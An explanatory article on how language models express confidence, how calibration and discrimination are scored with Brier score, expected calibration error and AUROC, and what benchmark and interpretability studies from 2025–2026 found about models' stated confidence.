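# How language models state confidence, separate evidence from inference, and revise after an error

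## What a confidence statement is and how it is scored

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text. When a chatbot answers a question, it can also state how confident it is, for example "I am 80% sure" or "this is probably right". Such a statement is a forecast of whether the answer is right. Researchers can score these statements by collecting many of them and checking how often the answers were right, much as meteorologists have long scored forecasts of rain.

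Readers use confidence statements to decide which answers to check, and so does software that acts on a model's output without human review. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one attaches low confidence to its wrong answers.

### Four places to read confidence from

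At each step, a language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, building the whole answer one token at a time. In the textbook's example, if the program picks "all", the probability of "the" coming next is 0.77.

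Token confidence comes straight from these probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher reads off the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, rescales them to add up to 1, and takes the largest. For a longer answer of m tokens, the natural figure is the product

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

where each factor is the probability the model gave that token after everything before it. The product shrinks as answers get longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each come to only 0.35, so researchers often take the m-th root, which brings the figure back to 0.9.

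This number measures only how likely a particular wording was. "Darwin", "Charles Darwin" and "It was Charles Darwin" are the same answer, but they divide the probability between them. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that token probabilities tracked accuracy better than any other signal on multiple-choice questions but fell behind hedging words when models answered freely, where the probabilities mostly reflected how fluent the text was. One way to avoid this problem is P(true), which Steyvers and Peters (2025) describe in their review, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. The model writes an answer and is then asked in a follow-up prompt whether that answer is true or false. The probability of the token "true" serves as the confidence.

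Confidence can be measured by agreement among repeated samples, without access to the probabilities. Because the program picks tokens at random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Terranova and colleagues ran each question ten times and took the share of the most common answer, so eight B's out of ten meant a confidence of 0.8. This method requires ten runs for every question, and with free text someone also has to decide which answers mean the same thing.

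A user can get a numerical confidence statement by asking a model for an answer and a percentage. The model generates the percentage token by token, like the rest of its text, so a stated "80%" need not equal the probability the model assigned to its answer.

A model can also state confidence with a hedge, such as "probably" or "I think". To score a hedge, a researcher must first convert it to a number, and people disagree on the number. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest probability that each phrase suggested to them. For English phrases, the two values were about 23 percentage points apart on average.

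Steyvers and Peters call token probabilities and agreement implicit measures because an outside observer has to work them out. They call stated numbers and hedges explicit measures, and chatbot users normally see only these. The four measures can give different results for the same answer, so a claim that a model "is well calibrated" means little unless you know which of them the researchers used.

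### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so one wrong answer given with 80% confidence doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated. A calibrated model would get about a fifth of such answers wrong.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high the confidence is on average. Psychologists and some machine-learning researchers call it metacognitive sensitivity, the term used in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026).

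A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that attaches 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding errors. If a model instead attached 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, a reader who knew to set the threshold between those two values could identify every mistake, but one who took the 98% at face value would be badly misled.

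A model that writes 99% on answers that are almost always right and 98% on answers that are almost always wrong is easier to fix than one that writes 70% on every answer. With enough past answers, an engineer can relabel the first model's numbers, so that 98% becomes something near 0% and 99% something near 100%. Relabelling can't separate the second model's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same number.

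A model's uncertainty may arise because a question has several valid answers or because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and 50% can be the right figure in both cases. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, the usual metrics treat the two cases alike, although retrieving a document would help only when knowledge is missing.

### The scores

All the common scores need two things for each answer: a confidence p between 0 and 1, and an outcome y that is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. For n answers, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between them:

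Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Without the square, the same sum gives the signed gap, which is simply average confidence minus accuracy:

Signed gap = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

The gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy is positive when the model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this gap alongside the Brier score because it shows the direction of the error. However, errors in opposite directions cancel, so a model that is very overconfident on half the questions and very underconfident on the other half can have a gap of zero.

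Expected calibration error prevents some of this cancelling. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares average confidence with accuracy inside each:

Expected calibration error = Σₖ (nₖ/n) × |average confidence in bin k − accuracy in bin k|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, so fuller bins count for more.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Only the ranking matters, so subtracting ten points from every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged. Steyvers and Peters caution that AUROC also tends to rise with accuracy on the task, so a model with a higher AUROC need not have better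 self-assessment.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. If it states 90% confidence in every answer, each right answer contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25. If it states 70% for every answer, the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21. If it states 95% for the seven right answers and 20% for the three wrong ones, the score is about 0.014. The table adds the other measures, using ten equal-width bins, and the 99% and 98% case from above.

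| Confidence on ten answers, seven right | Brier score | Signed gap | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | 0.25 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 70% on all | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% on the right, 20% on the wrong | 0.014 | +0.025 | 0.095 | 1 |
| 99% on the right, 98% on the wrong | 0.288 | +0.287 | 0.287 | 1 |

Lowering the stated confidence from 90% to 70% removes all of the miscalibration but improves the Brier score by only 0.04. Nearly all the remaining improvement comes from giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Expected calibration error ranks the flat 70% above the 95% and 20% split, which is the wrong order for almost any practical purpose.

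Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, sets out the algebra behind this, which weather forecasters have used for decades:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster gets by always stating the overall accuracy. If that accuracy is q, the score is q(1 − q), as *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes. For seven right out of ten, that is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The flat 90% forecast adds 0.04 for miscalibration and subtracts nothing for discrimination. The 95% and 20% split subtracts the full 0.21 for discrimination and adds about 0.014 for miscalibration, because both figures are slightly off.

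Resin also shows that judging recalibration methods by calibration error alone can favor one that makes predictions worse overall. He re-examined an earlier comparison of methods for recalibrating image classifiers, in which the winning method had the lowest calibration error. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, that method cut the miscalibration part of the Brier score from 0.063 to 0.009 (in hundredths). But the full Brier score more than doubled, from 0.78 to 1.83 on the same scale, and accuracy fell from 95% to 89%.

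The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores hard to compare, so they are best read alongside accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.09, while one that is right half the time and always states 50% scores 0.25, although neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Guessing on four-option questions with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as a baseline. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations. Giving language models the same questions does not quite meet this condition, because each model's confidence is about its own answers, and those differ.

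### Why honest reporting gets the best score

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she actually believes. It is strictly proper, in Gneiting and Raftery's terms, because no other report does equally well. The proof is short. Say she believes an answer has probability q of being right, and reports p. With probability q her penalty is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it is p². Her expected penalty is therefore

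q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She controls only (p − q)², which is zero when p = q. If she believes 70% and reports 70%, her expected score is 0.21. Reporting 100% raises it to 0.30.

Squaring the difference between p and y is essential because a penalty equal to the plain distance rewards exaggeration. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, the expected value of that penalty is 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%.

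The Brier score was originally meant to avoid tempting forecasters to state anything other than what they expected. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and a forecaster who couldn't tell the rainy occasions from the dry ones did best by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time. That forecaster scored 0.42 because Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain". Most language-model papers use a one-sided formula, which gives half as much, 0.21.

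Unlike a forecaster, a language model is affected by a proper scoring rule's incentive only if developers use the score in training. When researchers use the rule only for evaluation, it has the more modest benefit that, on average, nobody can improve a model's score by shifting its stated probabilities away from the true frequencies.

### Why calibration error depends on the bins

Expected calibration error is not a proper scoring rule. A model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence gets a perfect score of zero, as the flat 70% did. The score also depends on where the researcher sets the edges of the bins.

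Suppose a model gives twenty answers at 65% confidence, of which fifteen are right, and twenty at 75%, of which thirteen are right. Its confidence is ten points too low in the first group and ten points too high in the second. A single bin from 60% to 80% has average confidence and accuracy of 70%, so the calibration error is zero. Splitting the bin at 70% gives an error of 0.10. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) makes the general point that binning can conceal opposite errors within a bin.

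The problem is worse with stated numbers, because models use very few of them. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values covered between 78% and 92% of its responses. Almost all answers then fall into one or two bins, and moving a bin's edge can shift many of them into a different bin. Using the same answers and stated confidences from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they computed an error of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers.

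Small samples also raise the estimated calibration error. A model that is right 70% of the time will get exactly seven out of ten answers right only about 27% of the time, and because the formula takes absolute values, deviations in either direction count as error. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the estimate therefore tends to be above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. A difference of a few hundredths between two models is weak evidence that one is better calibrated, unless the bins were the same and the samples were large.

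### Truth and source support

Every score so far relies on y, a judgement of whether the answer was right. Checking an answer against a cited document instead measures source support, the degree to which an identified text, record or tool result backs a claim as worded. A claim can have source support and still be false. Raters who follow the instructions in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) judge only whether an answer accurately represents the source document, not whether the document is correct or trustworthy.

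Whether a statement is true is separate from whether a cited source supports it, as the American presidential election of 1948 shows. "Harry Truman won", with no citation, is true but has no source support. "Thomas Dewey won", with a citation to the *Chicago Daily Tribune* of 3 November 1948, is false, although the paper's front-page headline, "Dewey Defeats Truman", supports the statement as worded.

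A percentage next to a claim can be a forecast that the claim is true or that a source supports it, and a reader has to know which to interpret the number. A model that assigns 99% to the uncited claim about Truman and 1% to the cited claim about Dewey gets a very good Brier score when the forecasts are scored against the truth. The same two numbers would get almost the worst possible score if they were scored against source support.

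## How sure models say they are and how often they are right

To score a model's stated confidence, a researcher first has to get a number from the model. Researchers can ask for it in several ways, which can give very different results for the same model.

### Ways of asking

The simplest way to get a model to state its confidence is to ask for an answer and a number in the same prompt. For their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explained that 50 means a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked for a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question and rescaled the probabilities when they didn't add up to 1. Unlike a single number, these probabilities show whether a model that puts 40% on B puts 38%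 on D or spreads the rest evenly.

When a question has no answer options, the researcher can ask the model for several guesses with a probability for each. The researcher can also offer a fixed list of phrases, such as "almost certain" and "about even", and assign a number to each phrase afterwards. Or the researcher can use a second prompt to ask for the model's confidence after it has answered. P(true) works this way, and so does a simpler variant in which the model writes a percentage for the answer it just gave.

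*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods on factual questions, such as naming someone who won a certain award between two given years. The researchers controlled how many answers were correct by choosing the years. The table gives average confidence for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

| Llama 3.1 70B | One correct answer | Six correct answers |
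|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Percentage stated with the answer | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| Several guesses, a percentage for each | 81.9% | 56.9% |
| P(true) | 79.2% | 75.4% |
| Percentage stated in a second prompt | 63.6% | 54.4% |
| Agreement among repeated samples | 51.3% | 35.9% |

On questions with one correct answer, the model appears overconfident by 47 points under the first method and by 3 points under the last. Just moving the request for a percentage to a second prompt lowers the average by 31 points.

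The second column shows a weakness of measuring confidence by agreement among samples. Wang and colleagues give the example of asking a model to name an over-the-counter headache drug. If 6 of 20 samples are acetaminophen, 12 ibuprofen and 2 wrong, 90% of the samples are correct, but agreement gives acetaminophen a confidence of only 30%. The drop was larger in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 8-billion-parameter one (15 points against 6), probably because the larger model can produce more of the correct answers and alternates among them.

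Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and Lin and colleagues (2022) showed that models can express calibrated confidence when suitably prompted, according to ffrench-Constant and colleagues. Later studies disagreed about which method of measuring confidence works best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reports that Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples, while Xiong and colleagues (2024) got better results from agreement among samples than from stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues also found that stated confidence was often too high, though less so in more capable models.

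### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, has 200 multiple-choice questions, fifty each of four kinds. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote them by hand and keep them private so they don't end up in training data. The spatial questions describe a physical scene, such as someone putting a marble into a mug with a hole in the bottom and then turning the mug over on a table. The mathematics questions require several exact steps. The word-lookup questions are about a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The unknowable questions have answers that someone on the spot could have checked but a model has almost no way of knowing, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

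The researchers asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each of the 200 questions three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best average Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875.

That baseline is hard to interpret because a random guesser is right only a quarter of the time, and these models were right far more often. The uncertainty term from the previous section is a more informative baseline. It is the Brier score a model would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. Subtracting the model's actual Brier score from it shows how much the model gained by varying its confidence from question to question.

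| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating that accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | +0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | +0.040 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | +0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | +0.029 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.007 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

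Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five models below the random baseline, but its confidence scored somewhat better than giving 67% on every question would have. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better by giving 55% on every question. Nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was badly overconfident on the spatial and word-lookup questions.

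ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. On the Brier score alone this is a thin result. The two leaders differ only beyond the third decimal, while their scores varied by 0.006 and 0.012 from run to run. The gains in the table make a better case, since Claude Opus 4.6 reached the same Brier score with lower accuracy and so must have got more out of its confidence. It also had the lower expected calibration error, 0.069 against 0.086, although a difference that small doesn't count for much on 200 questions.

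The human baseline comes from a single volunteer, who answered all the questions in one session with internet access and exactly one minute per question. The volunteer's Brier score of 0.105 is about the same as the best models', and the volunteer's gain from varying confidence is the largest in the table. But one person's results can't show how well people in general would do.

On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence but were right far more than 25% of the time. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence and consider it preferable to overconfidence for most uses. The prompt may have contributed to the underconfidence, since it gave 25 as the number for a random guess. The answers may also be easier to guess than "unknowable" suggests, since a kiosk is more likely to be some colors than others. The volunteer got 28% of these questions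 right.

The handling of refusals makes a few of the scores somewhat less certain. Some models declined to answer some questions, mostly word-lookup questions and usually on copyright grounds. ffrench-Constant and colleagues write that they scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, but their results table counts only the other responses. This matters most for GPT-5 Nano, which gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time. The Claude models in the table above had no refusals.

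### Confidence against known probabilities

An answer to an ordinary question is either right or wrong, so a researcher can check a stated confidence of 70% only by pooling it with those for many other answers. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a question set for which they could calculate the correct percentage for each question. Each question described a person by sex and an age they had reached, for example an American man who had lived to at least 25. The model guessed the person's age at death and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

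The true probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration, which list the chance qᵢ that a person who reaches age i will die at that age. For someone who has reached age a, the chance of reaching a later age i is

Sᵢ = (1 − qₐ) × (1 − qₐ₊₁) × … × (1 − qᵢ₋₁)

The probability that death comes within r years of a guess k is then the sum of Sᵢ × qᵢ over all ages i from k − r to k + r. Suppose a woman has reached 90, the model guesses that she will die at 91, with a radius of one year, and the chances of dying at 90, 91 and 92 are 16%, 18% and 20% (round numbers for illustration). The probability of a hit is 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.18 + 0.84 × 0.82 × 0.20, or about 0.45. If the model states 80%, its confidence is 35 points too high, regardless of when she dies.

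The design also gives an objective measure of difficulty. Each question has a best possible guess, and the less likely that guess is to hit, the harder the question. Averaged over all the LifeEval questions, the best possible guesses would hit 56.8% of the time.

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to their main analyses before running them. They listed their departures from the plan, including scoring LifeEval answers by life-table probability. Their May 2026 paper covers 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, tested on LifeEval and five existing question sets. Across all the sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

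The 9-point average combines large errors in both directions. In LifeEval with a radius of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a radius of 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. The other question sets followed the same pattern. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, OpenAI's GPT-4o stated 86% confidence and was right 36% of the time. On reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, OpenAI's o3 stated 76% confidence and was right 98% of the time.

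Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues explain it by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy that responds too weakly to difficulty. The true probability rose by 82 points from the smallest LifeEval radius to the largest, while stated confidence rose by only 46. Anyone whose confidence moves that little will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, even without vanity or wishful thinking.

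A single figure for a model's overconfidence therefore depends heavily on the questions. A benchmark limited to questions that current models find hard will probably show overconfidence, while one that uses school science will show underconfidence. For someone using a model, the useful figure is one measured on questions about as hard as their own.

On LifeEval, the stated confidence of the five models marketed as reasoning models had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other six. Some of this advantage may come from memorization, because the life tables are public. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, Michael and colleagues found strong signs of specific table values in 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. But memorization can't explain all of the advantage, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost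 no such signs and still had an expected calibration error of 0.04, lower than that of any non-reasoning model. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers kept only responses without signs of memorization.

The data cleaning is a weaker point of the study. To compare models on the same questions, the researchers kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable format, which cut the LSAT set from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 responses in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure" instead of following the format. These were too few to change the averages, but they were among the clearest expressions of doubt in the data.

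### The same answers, measured differently

Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token confidence for three models and found stated confidence slightly better calibrated in most cases. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from this because the models had written out their reasoning before answering. Once a text contains "therefore the answer should be C", the token C is almost certain to come next, even if the reasoning is weak.

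Kim and Kang measured how much such choices matter. They asked five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for a short answer and a probability on four sets of questions, which made 20 combinations of model and question set. They then held fixed each answer's wording, its stated confidence and the verdict on whether it was right, and changed only the text in front of the answer when they read off its token probabilities. One condition used the bare question, and another used the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability.

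The same answers had an average token confidence of 15% after the bare question and 73% after the original prompt. This is probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so a one-word answer is an unlikely opening even if the model has the fact right. Most of the increase appeared as soon as Kim and Kang added an instruction to give only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, which is consistent with this explanation.

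Token confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its average AUROC rose from 0.57 with the bare question to 0.76 with the original prompt, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.70 because the stated numbers had not changed. Switching from the bare question to the original prompt would therefore usually change a researcher's conclusion about which measure discriminates better, from stated confidence to token confidence. The better measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where the statistical intervals showed a clear winner under both prompts. It also changed in 8 of 20 when Kim and Kang judged by expected calibration error.

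The calibration result depends largely on accuracy. Token confidence was too low with the bare question in 18 of the 20 combinations and too high with the original prompt in all 20. If a model is right 80% of the time, a confidence of 73% is much closer to the truth than 15%, but 15% is closer if the model is right 30% of the time. A study with easy questions can therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same two methods from one with hard questions, even if both are carefully done.

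The comparison also depended on how answers were marked. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer, instead of accepting answers that contained it, the difference in expected calibration error between the two methods changed by 0.18 in the bare condition. Using a different formula for calibration error changed that difference by less than 0.03.

In a further test, the researchers supplied an answer and had the model write only the probability. The form of a correct answer affected these models' stated confidence about twice as much as whether an answer was correct. Confidence was 11 points higher for a question's main reference answer than for another accepted form of it, but only 6 points higher than for a plausible wrong answer taken from another model. The models gave the reference answer and the wrong answer the same probability in 46% of pairs.

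The study used English questions with short answers, and the largest model in its follow-up checks had 72 billion parameters, so the size of these effects could be quite different in the leading commercial models. The practical advice is more likely to apply to them. A company that uses a confidence threshold to decide which answers go to a human should set it with the same prompt it uses in production. A published claim that one method is better calibrated than another is hard to use without the full prompt.

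### Correcting confidence with rival answers

A model's tendency to accept the answers it is shown suggests a way to correct its stated confidence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) describes a model that has little information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan. It might give a 60% chance that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that he was born in 1990. Since he can't have been born in both years, the total of 120% shows that the model is accepting whatever year it is shown. The paper calls this suggestibility.

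Their method has the model produce several rival answers, or distractors, to its own question and state its confidence in each one in a separate prompt. If c₀ is the confidence in the original answer and c₁, c₂ and so on are the confidences in the rivals, then

adjusted confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …)

If the model gives 60% to each of two years, the adjusted figure for each is 0.6/1.2, or 50%. A third year at 30% would lower those two figures to 40%. If the model gives 95% to one year and only 1% or 2% to the others, the total stays below 1 and the 95% is not adjusted. The method needs a separate prompt for each candidate, because a model that sees all the candidates together can make its numbers add up to 100%, which removes the evidence of suggestibility.

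The weights w discount a rival answer that repeats another rival or doesn't contradict the original answer. A small language model trained to detect entailment and contradiction compares the candidates to find these cases. In a test on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, removing the weights roughly doubled the expected calibration error of this adjusted confidence.

The full method averages the adjusted confidence with the share of repeated samples that agree with the answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin used five rivals and five samples per question. The table gives their results for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI chose to be difficult for strong models.

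| GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(true) | 0.547 | 0.549 | 0.644 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.750 |
| Distractor method, using token probabilities | 0.089 | 0.183 | 0.786 |
| Distractor method, using only text | 0.161 | 0.251 | 0.605 |

The version that uses token probabilities is clearly the best of these. It takes about a third more computation than ten plain samples, but in a test with Qwen3-8B even 100 plain samples did not match it. The version in the last row, which uses only the model's text, brings average confidence closer to accuracy than plain agreement does, but it is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and its Brier score is practically the same.

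The method also spreads out the confidence scores. With Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, about a third of all pairs of answers had exactly the same P(true) confidence before the correction, and almost none did afterward. Ties make it harder to set a threshold. In an example from *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, keeping only predictions above a threshold gave 97.9% accuracy but rejected 23.6% of them. Reaching 98% meant rejecting 39.7%, because so many predictions shared the same confidence.

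The distractor method should have some trouble with questions that have several correct answers. If two drugs both treat headaches, for example, the answers don't contradict each other, so the weights should stop one from counting against the other. But the weights don't protect the half of the score that comes from repeated samples, which would fall as it did in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

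### How often newer models guess

The newest models in ConfidenceBench are Claude Opus 4.6 and the Gemini 3.1 models, and several generations have followed them. For models from late 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a related but different measurement, called a hallucination rate. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test behind it in *AA-Omniscience*. They asked models difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, without giving them access to search. In the prompt, they told the models to answer only if confident and that declining was better than being wrong. Another model then marked each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

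The rate leaves out the questions that the model got right:

Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rates below are roughly how often a model guesses when it can't answer a question. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score on the test in October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), but that score combines accuracy and guessing, so it doesn't show how often the model guessed. Rates can change quickly within one company's models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. The September and November figures may come from different versions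 of the test, so they don't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra.

None of these percentages is a calibration score, because the models never state a probability. Each response shows only whether the model chose to answer, which depends on both its confidence and its threshold for answering. If one perfectly calibrated model answers whenever it is at least 40% sure and another only when it is more than 90% sure, the first will have a much higher hallucination rate, even though both models' confidence matches their accuracy. The instruction to answer "if confident" doesn't specify a threshold. Jackson and colleagues also compute an index that adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining. Under that rule, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, and a model that did this perfectly would still give many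 wrong answers.

Because the hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, it can also be lower for a model whose answers are wrong more often. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, while another gets 20 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 60. The first has a hallucination rate of 20/40, or 50%, and the second has a rate of 20/80, or 25%. But when they do answer, the first model is wrong 25% of the time and the second is wrong 50% of the time.

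Two older models appear in both kinds of test, and they rank in opposite order. GPT-5 at high effort had a good Brier score of 0.121 on ConfidenceBench, but a hallucination rate of 81% in the 2025 results of Jackson and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191 on ConfidenceBench, slightly worse than the random baseline, yet it had one of the lowest hallucination rates in 2025 and the best overall index. The tests use different questions and formats, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model that rarely guesses would be right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence.

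## What inside the model produces the stated number

A model writes "80%" the same way it writes any other text, so the number could be little more than an imitation of people who call themselves 80% sure. It could also reflect something the model computed about its answer. Calibration scores can't show which explanation is right, because a model that had only learned to give lower numbers for chemistry than for history might still get a decent score. Researchers have therefore looked inside open models, whose internal values anyone can read and change.

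### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers, a few dozen in the models discussed here. Each layer updates each token's activations, a list of several thousand numbers. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones.

A linear probe is a formula that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for correctness, a researcher records the activations h for many answers, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b separates right answers from wrong ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations.

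Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs. The researcher subtracts the average activations of low-confidence cases from those of high-confidence cases to get a direction v, then adds v, multiplied by a number α, to the model's activations. If the stated confidence rises and falls with α, then v influences the stated confidence.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. A researcher can scramble an answer so that the stated confidence drops sharply, then restore the original activations at a single token and layer. If the confidence returns, those activations carried enough of the missing information to restore it.

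*Representation Without Control* (2026) explains that a probe isn't enough by itself, because activations can contain information that has no effect on what the model does. Steering and patching test whether that information has an effect.

### Confidence stored next to the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model works out its confidence before or after someone requests it. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on trivia questions. Their prompt contained, in order, a question, the model's short answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating. Because the line break comes before the instructions, its activations can't reflect the request for a rating.

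Steering at the line break moved the rating up and down, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also moved it, but most strongly in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. We would expect this order if the model stored its confidence at the line break and retrieved it later.

The patching results are consistent with this. When the researchers replaced the activations of the answer's tokens with averages, the rating fell to the lowest category. Restoring the line break's activations partly recovered the rating, but restoring those of the neighboring token had no effect. Copying the line break's activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, even though the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had no such effect, so the line break's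 activations contained more than the content of the answer.

In a further test, the researchers blocked the final colon from receiving information from chosen earlier tokens. Blocking information from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking it from an irrelevant token. Blocking it from the line break changed up to 21% with a short prompt but made no difference with the long one, possibly because the information had also spread to the hundred or more tokens in between.

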